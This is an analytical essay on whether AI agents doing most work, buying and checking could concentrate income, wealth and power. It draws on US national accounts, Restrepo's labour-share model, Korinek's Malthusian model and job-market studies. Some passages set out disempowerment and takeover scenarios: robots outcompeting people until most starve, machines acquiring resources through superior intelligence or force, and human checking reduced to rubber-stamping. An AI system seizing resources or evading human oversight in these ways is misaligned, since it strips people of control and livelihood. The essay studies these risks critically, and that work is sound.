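# Concentration of economic power when machines do most of the buying, working and checking

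## The three roles people play in an economy, and the argument that machines could take them

People play three roles in a market economy. They earn by working, spend what they earn, and check that work is sound and that payments go where they should. Machines have done part of each role for decades, through payroll programs, automatic stock reordering and bank fraud filters. Some economists and AI researchers now worry that if AI systems took over most of all three roles, income, ownership and political power would end up with very few people. They mainly have in mind AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks, including purchases, with little step-by-step direction from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Much of their argument concerns shares of national income and spending.

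### The circular flow

Textbooks describe an economy as a circular flow between households and firms. Households supply work. They also supply capital, because they own the buildings, equipment and companies, directly or through pension funds and banks. Firms pay wages for the work, and dividends, interest and rent for the capital. Households spend this money on what firms make, which gives firms the revenue to pay them again.

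Suppose firms sell output worth 100 in a year and pay 60 in wages and 40 to the owners of capital. Households spend 80 of their 100 and save 20, which firms borrow to buy new machines. Firms can sell everything they made because total spending is 100. It could still be 100 if wages were only 30, as long as owners spent more.

In practice, wages make up a large part of the circle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses coffee as an example. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their jobs, mostly out of self-interest, and because the buyer has the money, mainly through being able to do useful work too.

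Governments, which tax and buy, and foreign trade complete the picture. National accountants sort spending on a country's output into four parts:

- Consumption is what households spend on goods and services for their own use.
- Investment is spending on things that will help to produce later, such as machines, buildings and software. (Buying shares does not count, since it only moves ownership from one person to another.)
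- Government purchases run from teachers' time to fighter jets.
- Net exports are exports minus imports.

The sum is final demand, which equals gross domestic product (GDP). It leaves out the inputs that firms use up in production, because the price of the finished good already includes them.

Demand for a thing is derived when people want it only because it helps to obtain or produce something else. Derived demand can still be part of final demand. A bakery wants flour and an oven in order to sell bread, so its demand for both is derived, but only the oven counts towards final demand, because it is an investment and the flour is an input. Similarly, a company that builds a data centre adds to final demand, though it wants the servers only for what they will produce. Demand for workers is also derived. If a machine can bake more cheaply than a baker, the bakery no longer wants the baker,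 even though people still want bread.

Investment can contribute a great deal to growth in a single quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, first estimated annualised GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 percent (*GDP Price Index*, 2026). The second estimate was 4.3 percent. Investment contributed 3.74 percentage points of that and consumer spending 2.78, while net exports subtracted 3.21, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026). Although investment added more to growth that quarter, consumption is still by far the largest part of total spending.

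### The current US shares

The labour share is the part of income that goes to people for their work. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it was 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest value in a series that starts in 1947. It includes employers' contributions to benefit plans as well as wages. The figure covers nonfarm business, which was about 76 percent of GDP in 2025, and excludes general government, nonprofit institutions and households. The agency calculated this preliminary figure from October's GDP data, before the upward revision to growth, and plans to publish updated figures on 8 December 2026.

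Across the whole economy, employee compensation came to 50.9 percent of gross domestic income (GDP measured by what people and firms earn) in 2025, down from 53.0 percent in 2021, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. The Bureau puts wages and salaries without benefits at 42.0 percent. The roughly half of income that isn't employee compensation includes profit, but also rent, interest, wear on machines and buildings, some taxes, and the earnings of self-employed people, many of whom work for a living.

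Over a longer period the share has risen and fallen. An earlier edition of the same Bureau of Economic Analysis series puts employee compensation at 49.5 percent in 1929, 58.4 percent at its peak in 1970 and 51.9 percent in 2024. Kulveit and colleagues describe the US labour share as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century, but a swing of almost nine points is hard to call stable. They use a different dataset, and the difference in level may come from how the share is defined. The decline from the 1970 peak also began long before anyone could deploy AI agents, so the present low is not by itself evidence of AI's effect on wages.

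Pay can also rise while labor's share of income falls. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Consumer spending was 67.9 percent of GDP in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*. It was about 68.0 percent in the last quarter of 2025, calculated from the dollar amounts in *Gross Domestic Product*, from Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research. Those amounts predate the September 2026 revision of the accounts. By the third quarter of 2026, households were spending at a rate of $22.3 trillion a year, according to the Bureau's *Personal Consumption Expenditures*.

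Consumer spending's share of GDP has also moved, from 81.8 percent in 1932, in the depths of the Depression, to 48.4 percent in 1944, when the government was buying for the war. Wages are the main source of most people's spending, but total consumption does not move in step with them. Between 1970 and 2024, employee compensation fell by about six and a half percentage points as a share of national income, while consumer spending rose from 60.3 to 67.9 percent of GDP. Consumption can rise while the wage share falls because households also spend income from capital and government benefits, and because they can borrow or save less.

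### Checking, the role that the diagram omits

The usual diagram of the circular flow has an arrow for each payment but leaves out the people who check that the payment is right. In any real economy, people put a good deal of effort into this checking. An inspector approves the wiring in a new building. A clerk matches the invoice to the delivery note before paying. A pharmacist questions an odd dose, and a shopper reads through her bank statement and finds a charge she never made.

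Verification is establishing that work meets its purpose and that transactions are valid, which means the right party authorised them and the amounts agree. A person or machine that does this is a validator. National accounts have no separate line for the role. An inspector's salary is counted in the labour share with everyone else's, and the time a shopper spends checking her bank statement isn't counted at all. So neither the labour share nor the consumption share shows how much of the checking people still do.

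Checking is treated as a separate role because a validator can refuse. A clerk who will not release a payment holds it up, whoever ordered it. When a firm automates the clerk's job, it saves a wage but also removes a person who could have stopped the payment. People can also lose this power while keeping the job. A manager who signs five hundred machine-written reports a day still draws her salary and is officially the validator, but she cannot read most of what she signs.

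### A scenario in which machines take the roles

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story of how this could go badly wrong without anyone intending it. Businesses hand their correspondence to language models by 2026, and from 2027 humanoid robots become common as assistants. Some jurisdictions grant robots legal rights. Human politicians all but promise to rubber-stamp the advice of their AI advisers, and some countries later let AI systems hold office themselves. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons who pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators and supporters. They soon outperform people at almost every economically valuable task and become the main producers and consumers. Only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically, as owners of robots in places where the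 law allows it. Stock indices come to reflect industries in which robots serve robots, and people become a minority of both voters and customers. Then landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, and most people starve. Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, present this as a possibility that people can still avoid. The dates aren't based on a model or data, but the story is useful for showing how changes that each look harmless could together lead to catastrophe.

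### Four kinds of concentration

"Concentration" means that few hold a large share of something, and writers on AI and the economy do not always say of what. It can be any of these:

- income, the money that people receive over a year;
- wealth, the assets that people own at a given moment;
- sales, the revenue of a market, which a few firms may divide among themselves;
- decisions, the choices about what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest.

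They often rise together, but they need not. For example, an economy might have a hundred people and ten firms of equal size, with total sales of 100. Ten people own all the firms in equal parts and do no paid work. The other ninety work for wages, including one manager in each firm who decides what it buys. At the start the firms pay 60 in wages and 40 in profit. Then machines replace much of the work, and wages drop to 20 while output stays at 100. Later all ten firms hand their purchasing to an AI agent from a single supplier, for a negligible fee.

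| | Start | After wages fall | After firms share one purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income going to the ten owners | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Company wealth held by the ten owners | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sales of the largest firm | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Firms' purchases under the largest single decision-maker | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The owners' share of income doubles while the market stays just as competitive, so a regulator who watched only sales would miss the change. The shared agent then concentrates decisions without affecting income. How much it concentrates them depends on who counts as deciding. The ten managers still decide if they set the rules and overrule the agent when they disagree, but if they accept whatever it picks, the decisions are made by one supplier's software.

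Ownership matters as much as wages here. If all hundred people had held equal stakes in the firms and earned equal wages, each would have received 1 both before and after the machines arrived. The labour share would still have fallen from 60 to 20 percent, but income would not have become concentrated.

The example also assumes that the owners spend or invest as much as the workers stop spending, so sales stay at 100. People who warn of "ghost GDP" doubt that this would happen. They use the term for output that statisticians record but that never reaches households as money to spend.

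### The argument in five premises

The case that AI could concentrate economic power, and political power with it, comes down to five premises.

1. **Machines do most paid work, so wages become a small share of income.** Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete across nearly all thinking work, which would leave fewer places to move to. A firm can also copy an AI system for the price of the compute (the computing capacity that runs it), while a human expert takes years to train.
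2. **Machines decide most purchases, or are what the purchases serve.** An agent that picks a family's groceries decides a purchase, but the food is still for people. A firm that buys chips and electricity to run more AI agents is buying for machines, even if a human manager signs the order. The premise holds if either becomes the norm. It does not require robots with legal rights and bank accounts of their own, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story.
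3. **Machines do most of the checking.** The reasoning is partly about speed and scale, since AI systems may produce far more work than people can look over. Competition comes into it as well: Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that do not.
4. **The income from machines goes to few owners.** This is the premise that turns a shift from wages to profits into a concentration of income, and in time of wealth.
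5. **People not needed in these roles lose political power.** A government that lives on taxes from AI companies, for instance, would have less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues call the wider process gradual disempowerment.

If all five hold, a small group, not necessarily human, ends up with most of the resources and most of the control over their use. Most of the debate has been about a few people gaining power over the rest, but Kulveit and colleagues add that much of the power could pass to AI systems themselves.

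Much of this argument is a forecast. Whether machines will do most of the paid work, make or motivate most of the purchases and carry out most of the checks depends on what future systems can do, what they cost and what the law permits. The claim that few people will own the machines is also a forecast, but more about property and taxation than about technology. In principle, future data could settle all of these questions.

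Two claims are causal, and counting would not settle them. The first, implied by the word "so" in the first premise, is that automating most work makes wages small relative to total income. The second is that people lose political power because the economy no longer needs them. Wages could shrink as a share of income for reasons unrelated to AI, and citizens have lost their rights in countries that depended heavily on their labour. Supporting either claim requires a mechanism detailed enough to show when it would fail, and evidence from cases with and without the supposed cause.

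## Machines as workers: how wages could stay positive while labour's share of income vanishes

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a mechanism by which automating most work could make wages small relative to total income. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025, models what would happen in the long run if computers could do every kind of valuable work and computing capacity kept growing. In his model, people keep working and as a group earn at least as much as before, but their share of national income falls towards zero.

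### How the model works

Restrepo treats the economy as a very long list of kinds of work, from growing food to writing novels. Each kind takes a certain amount of compute to match one person's output, and that amount is infinite if nobody knows how to make a computer do the work.

He then assumes that every job can eventually be done with a finite amount of compute, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). This makes automation feasible, but some jobs might take so much compute that nobody would bother. The definition also covers physical work, for which he counts the energy machines use along with their compute. He also assumes that compute grows without limit, although it is limited at any given moment, and a firm that uses it for one job can't use it for another.

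The model also divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing forever only if the amount of that work or its price also keeps growing. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, science, logistics and national security. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics. These examples are illustrative, since the boundary depends on what people in the future want.

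The rest follows in three steps.

1. **Computers end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work.** Suppose they did everything except maintain power lines. More compute would expand the rest of the economy, but the number of line workers would stay the same, so maintenance would hold everything else back. Its price would rise until firms found it worth spending compute on.
2. **Output becomes linear in compute and labour.** Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, a person who does a job frees the compute that would otherwise have done it. A worker is then worth a certain number of units of compute, and the economy can add people and machines together. Before AGI they often multiply each other's output, as when a better tool makes a carpenter more productive.
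3. **The cost of compute caps the wage.** No employer pays a worker more than it would cost to rent the compute that does the same job.

The first step seems to conflict with comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. By that logic, people should keep some bottleneck work to themselves. Restrepo replies that the principle doesn't require both sides to specialise. If one country is large enough, as the machines would be in this comparison, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

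If all work is bottleneck work, the second step gives a simple formula:

Output = A × (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the compute needed to replace all workers in the most compute-intensive work they can do. A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. The formula assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

Each worker's wage is the compute it would take to replace them multiplied by A, the income from one unit of compute. As machine compute grows, A settles at a positive value, so wages do too. Labour's share of income is human compute (the compute it would take to replace all workers) divided by the sum of human and machine compute. Human compute stays fixed while machine compute grows without limit, so labour's share tends to zero.

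Supplementary work does not stop labour's share of income from vanishing. Firms may leave some of it entirely to people, but only because those people cost less than the compute that would replace them. If potters' pay rose above the cost of that compute, for example, firms would switch to machine-made pots. Potters could therefore keep their jobs forever, but their pay would not keep up with the growth of the economy.

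### A worked example

Imagine 100 people who each do work that would otherwise take one unit of compute, and let each unit add 1 to output.

| Machine compute | Output | Wage per person | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

In this example, labour's share has fallen from 50 to 1 percent even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut, because all of the growth went to the owners of compute. As in the earlier example with ten firms, income inequality depends on who owns the machines, and someone still has to buy the output.

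### How much compute it would take

In his calibration, Restrepo measures compute in flops, the basic arithmetic operations that computers can perform per second. He puts one person at 10^15 to 10^18 flops, based on estimates of what the human brain does, and multiplies by billions of people. He says total compute could eventually reach 10^54 flops. With 8 billion people at the upper estimate, labour's share of income would then be less than one part in 10^26. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10^18 flops for all human brains combined, but in Restrepo's paper it is the upper estimate for a single brain.

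The figure of 10^54 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates for the very distant future, but the argument doesn't depend on a number that large. Restrepo puts current capacity at 10^21 flops, which is about an eight-thousandth of human compute even on the lower estimate for the brain. Compute would have to grow between 800,000-fold and 800-million-fold for labour's share in his formula to fall to 1 percent. By his figures, it has grown about a thousandfold since 2007. At that pace, the share would take very roughly 35 to 55 years to reach 1 percent.

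That range is rough because the number of operations in a brain may be a poor guide to how much computing power a person's job requires, and better algorithms could greatly reduce that amount. The formula also applies only once computers can do all bottleneck work, and nobody knows when that will be.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often use a single number, the elasticity of substitution, to describe how machines affect wages. It measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative price changes. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2 percent more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2.

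If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above one, firms increase their use of compute by a larger proportion than its price falls, so they spend more on it relative to wages and labour's share of income shrinks. If the elasticity is below one, they spend less on compute relative to wages, and labour's share grows even as machines multiply. At exactly one, the shares don't change.

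In the standard model with a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of wages to compute income is proportional to (labour ÷ compute) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. The table applies this formula to the same 100 people, who start with 100 units of compute, an output of 200 and a wage of 1. Compute then grows to 9,900 units.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
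| 0.5 | 396 | 3.92 | 99% |
| 1 | 1,990 | 9.95 | 50% |
| 2 | 5,995 | 5.47 | 9% |
| Infinite | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1% |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, scarce labour limits output, which less than doubles, and workers receive nearly all of it. When the elasticity is 2, pay rises more than fivefold, but labour's share of income collapses.

Restrepo's long run corresponds to the bottom row, although he doesn't assume an infinite elasticity of substitution between tasks. A house needs both foundations and a roof, and extra foundations are a poor substitute for a roof. Compute can still replace labour as a whole if it can build both. So an elasticity estimated from decades when machines could do only some tasks is a poor guide to a time when they can do all of them.

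### Whether workers would be better off

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI. If total wages fell below their old level, a small fraction of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce as people did before, which would add more to output than their departure took away. In a competitive economy no such improvement is left to make, so total wages can't have fallen.

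This result is about total wages, and individual workers can do much worse. Restrepo describes two ways the transition could go. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least of it. A worker's pay dips while machines take over one of her tasks and recovers after she has moved to others, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the know-how is missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, so pay moves in jumps. People whose work machines can't yet do earn a large premium, and they lose it when machines can do their last remaining task.

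Lichtenberg sees a similar pattern in today's building trades. Construction workers on US data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32 percent more than those on other sites, according to the hiring platform Skillit. The higher pay is consistent with a temporary premium, but a building boom would also raise pay even if machines never became able to do the work.

In *Discussion*, the published comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no compute, but today's workers already live with a good deal of automation, and moving from there to full automation might not help them. The comment cites research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that wages fell when automation took over the most expert tasks in a job. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian also worry that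 owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work contributes, whereas Restrepo assumes workers are always paid that amount.

The zone without AGI also has to compete with the machines for land and electricity. Suppose a worker earns 1 and spends 0.4 on food. If data centres and solar farms outbid farmers for land and the price of food triples, her food costs 1.2, which is more than she earns. Her employer has no reason to pay her more, because the compute that could replace her hasn't become more expensive. People starve in this way at the end of Critch and Tsimerman's story.

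Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other finite resources matter, and he offers two replies. The first is that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The second is that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labour. But someone who rents a flat and owns no shares has only her wage, which could fall below subsistence even as the total rose. Her outcome depends on whether the supply of land and energy keeps pace with what the machines use, and Restrepo models neither land nor energy separately.

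### Work that stays human

The labour share would not vanish if machines could do 99 percent of tasks but the economy could not grow without one kind of work that only people could do. As compute made everything else plentiful, that work would limit growth and its price would keep rising, much as in the top row of the elasticity table.

But a task that machines can't do protects labour's share of income only if the economy can't grow without it. Thompson and colleagues point out that output can grow without limit once machines can do some set of tasks that is sufficient for growth, even if they never learn the rest.

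People may also prefer to have certain work done by a person. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, is available at any hour, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. If such a system needs a vast amount of compute, firms in his model may leave therapy to people.

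This is convincing where people want a result, such as a cure for a sick child. It is less convincing for sport, the example that Thompson and colleagues use. Spectators care that a human struggled and won, so a faster machine isn't a better athlete. People still watch human chess players even though programs have beaten the best for decades. Perhaps no finite amount of compute could do this kind of work, in which case Restrepo's first assumption fails.

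How much that matters depends on how much people spend on it. In the worked example, human work would have to bring in 5,000 of the 10,000 units of income to keep labour's share at 50 percent, and each person would then earn 50 instead of 1. Thompson and colleagues suggest that spending could shift in this direction, because people spend more of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. They also mention goods that people want for status, and a portrait by a living painter could well become one. Restrepo's assumption of constant returns rules out changes in how people divide their spending as they get richer, because it applies to what consumers value as well as to how firms produce.

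Much of health care and education may still fit Restrepo's account, though, since patients and students mostly want to get well or learn something. The remaining services might employ few people. A football league with a billion viewers needs only a few hundred players, so sport could keep up labour's share of income without helping most workers much.

Labour's share could also stop falling if compute stops growing. In Restrepo's formula, if machine compute levelled off at three times human compute, labour would keep 25 percent of income. Thompson and colleagues think such a levelling off is a real possibility. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that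 employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Better algorithms could offset slower progress in chips. According to the cited estimates, they improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. A slowdown in chips alone might therefore only delay Restrepo's result. Preventing it would require a slowdown in both chips and algorithms, or a limit on how much people are willing to spend on compute.

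### What has happened to jobs so far

In Restrepo's model, everyone keeps working while labour's share of income goes to zero. High employment is therefore no evidence against his conclusion, and job losses in a few occupations would be only weak evidence for it. Employment data can still help show whether firms have begun to use AI in place of people.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could help with or take over their tasks, and compared headcounts with those of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

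Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent, while in the other three it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed group therefore ended about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, starting from 100). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

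The gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Firms that hire fewer juniors also train fewer future experts. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to hand over tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. Base pay varied little with exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and pay in shares.

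Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. There are several reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs tend to need a degree. When the authors compared the most with the least exposed fifth of occupations, the relative decline was about 18 percentage points, but only 9 after they controlled for the share of college graduates. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. AI could also be the cause, if it is best at what people learn in college.
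- **Timing.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and began to lose ground before ChatGPT existed. Their relative decline since mid-2020 is about 30 points, of which 13 only undid the boom.
- **Remote work.** David Deming, a Harvard economist, dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT and suspects remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for it, and the decline shrank only from 18 to 15 points.
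- **The sample.** It contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024 the gap was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, against 13 in the payroll data for the same years.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, and compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers because most new graduates look for work in those months. The group's unemployment rate in summer 2026 was 7.3 percent, between the 6.3 percent of 2022 and the 7.8 percent of 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora*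 (2026).

The rate also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one. That added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

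Both results can be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a hotel manager lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. In the payroll data, jobs in less exposed occupations did grow. A household survey also contains far fewer young graduates than a payroll company's records, so it could miss a modest effect. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI* reports that the most exposed roles changed in the direction we would expect if AI were causing harm, but not by enough to rule out chance.

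Newer evidence is mixed. An analysis by Yale's Budget Lab on 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs study, published two weeks later, of more than 15,000 people who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than others to find new work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be without a job a year later. But the survey has no question about whether AI caused a job loss, so Goldman Sachs inferred this from the occupation, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position.

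Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 US firms. Two-thirds of the firms said they hire fewer people than they would without AI, but only two had eliminated a job and laid someone off. Nine had cut back on contractors, while ten had hired people because of AI. All 58 are Anthropic's customers, so they probably use AI more than most. Still, the pattern of fewer hires and few layoffs matches the payroll data.

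Counts of announced layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on employment. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the layoff count leaves out people whom firms would have hired if not for AI.

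So far, AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, but it has not visibly reduced employment overall. Machines are still far from doing most paid work. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and even among them total employment fell by only about 2 percent.

None of these studies measures labour's share of income either. Restrepo's mechanism would become visible if pay for a job began to follow the price of the compute that can do it. At least some firms already compare the two. In an interview with Anthropic's economists, one person said their firm was buying tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for use, instead of hiring people.

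## Machines as customers: buying for a person, for a firm, or for themselves

When a firm buys tokens instead of hiring someone, a person has usually made that choice and expects to profit from it. The second premise of the argument about concentrated power is a stronger claim, that machines will decide most purchases or that most purchases will serve machines. People use "machine customer" for both, but a family whose software orders the groceries is in a very different position from a family that has to outbid software for land and electricity.

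### Three kinds of machine customer

To tell the cases apart, it helps to ask who decides what to buy, whose money pays for it and whose purpose it serves.

- **An agent that shops for a person** chooses the goods, but the person pays for them and uses them.
- **An agent that buys for a firm** spends the firm's money on things the firm needs in order to produce something else, so the demand is derived. People benefit if they own the firm or want what it sells.
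- **A system that buys for itself** controls money or other resources and spends them on its own operation, such as chips, electricity, repairs and further copies.

A person or firm that uses a shopping agent can change its instructions or take away its money. In practice, nobody can do this to a system that buys for itself, even if the law names an owner.

A refrigerator that reorders milk is buying for the family, which pays for the milk and drinks it, even though the software decides when to order. It is less clear whom the refrigerator is buying for if the manufacturer earns a commission from one dairy and programs the refrigerator to prefer it. The family's spending then partly serves the manufacturer, though the family may not notice any difference in the milk.

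A trading program that runs a pension fund's portfolio may choose thousands of trades a day that no person looks at, but it is investing the members' savings to pay their pensions. People can therefore receive nearly all the benefit even when a machine makes almost every decision.

In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander imagines a company that no person effectively controls. It starts out making batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into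 trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and no human purpose is left in the business.

| | Who decides | Whose money | Whose purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator that reorders milk | Software, within the family's settings | The family's | The family's |
| Pension fund's trading program | Software, within the fund's limits | The members' savings | The members' retirement |
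| Alexander's battery company | Software | The company's, and no person can redirect it | The company's own growth |

Software makes the buying decisions in every row of the table, so the share of purchases it decides is a poor guide to whom an economy serves. A better guide is whether a person can take the money out or change what it buys. If Alexander's company still paid dividends to human shareholders, it would look much more like the pension fund.

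An agent can describe a purchase as its own when it is still buying on a person's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself. The employee it represented had told it that it could buy itself one thing for under $5. The money came out of her budget and she could have told it to buy nothing, so the agent was still carrying out her request, though an unusual one.

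### People and machines as rivals for resources

Economists normally treat people as the agents an economy serves, and machines as objects people use. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Anton Korinek, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, drops this distinction and describes both as entities that absorb resources and supply factors of production, including work. People absorb food and machines absorb electricity, he told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, but the economic function is the same. In the school's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he argues that a human-centred outlook keeps people from seeing how easily machines can replace many human skills.

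In his model, each population grows, holds steady or shrinks depending on how much its members absorb. The amount that keeps it steady is the subsistence level. For people this means enough to live and raise the next generation, and for machines it means enough to pay for power, repairs and replacements.

The two populations compete because something they both need, such as land or energy, is in fixed supply. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would use up any gain in food production and push people back to subsistence. Korinek's version is a Malthusian race between people and machines. In his simplest example, machines can do everything people can:

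Output = land^α × (work by people + work by machines)^(1 − α)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much output depends on land.

Let α be one half, so that output is the square root of land times work, and let there be 100 units of land. Every person and every machine needs one unit of output a year to keep going, and a machine does the work of six people. The formula then allows these steady states, among others:

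| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| As many people as possible | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| As many machines as possible | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Machines can be good for people in this model, since the land supports 180 people with machines and only 100 without them. But a machine that did the work of fewer than two people would use up more output than it added, leaving people worse off.

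The middle row also depends on who owns the land. With 120 machines, one more person adds only a sixth of a unit to output, so that is the competitive wage. All 180 people earn 30 in total. The machines earn 120, which just covers their upkeep, and the remaining 150 is rent on the land. People survive because they own the land and live mostly on the rent. If the rent went into building more machines instead, people would have only their wages, and nobody could live on a sixth of a unit.

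In the bottom row, output is twice that of the middle row, and nobody is alive to use it. Korinek concludes that an economy does not need people to provide demand. Machines could produce solely for machines, and this economy would be doing well by the usual measures.

He also shows what happens if machines keep getting more productive. The number of people, and what each of them can add to output, both fall towards zero unless one of these conditions holds:

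1. People keep all the property, including the land and the machines.
2. Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into people's food and other goods.
3. Machines need something that only people can make.

Restrepo's gentler conclusion about total wages sets aside the competition for land and energy that drives Korinek's model.

The model's weak point is its assumption that people have more children whenever they can afford to, so that progress increases the population but never makes people richer. In rich countries over the past two centuries, incomes rose many times over while birth rates fell. But the part of the model that matters most for the argument doesn't depend on this assumption, because people who can't afford food will die out regardless of how many children they would have if they were rich.

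*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes several ways machines could come to own resources. People could give them property to start with, and the machines could accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people. Machines could also obtain resources outside the market, through superior intelligence or by force. They would not need to be conscious to do any of this. A computer virus, for example, already absorbs computing resources that nobody meant it to have.

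Korinek suggests that large technology companies are an early form of such machines, because they absorb growing resources to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have little control. He cites the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. The comparison is limited, because those companies were buying equipment to earn profits, and their shareholders could sell their shares at a price that reflected those profits. By the three questions above, they were firms buying for their owners. Korinek also points to the falling labour share and the rising price of land in Silicon Valley, but both have many other possible causes.

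### Whether demand has to end with people

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, take the more conventional view that demand for AI agents is derived demand. In their example, people have an agent compile a list of prices for gas grills because they want a grill, and because the agent chooses better than they would or saves them effort, not because they enjoy watching it work. On this view, an economy full of agents still exists to satisfy human wants.

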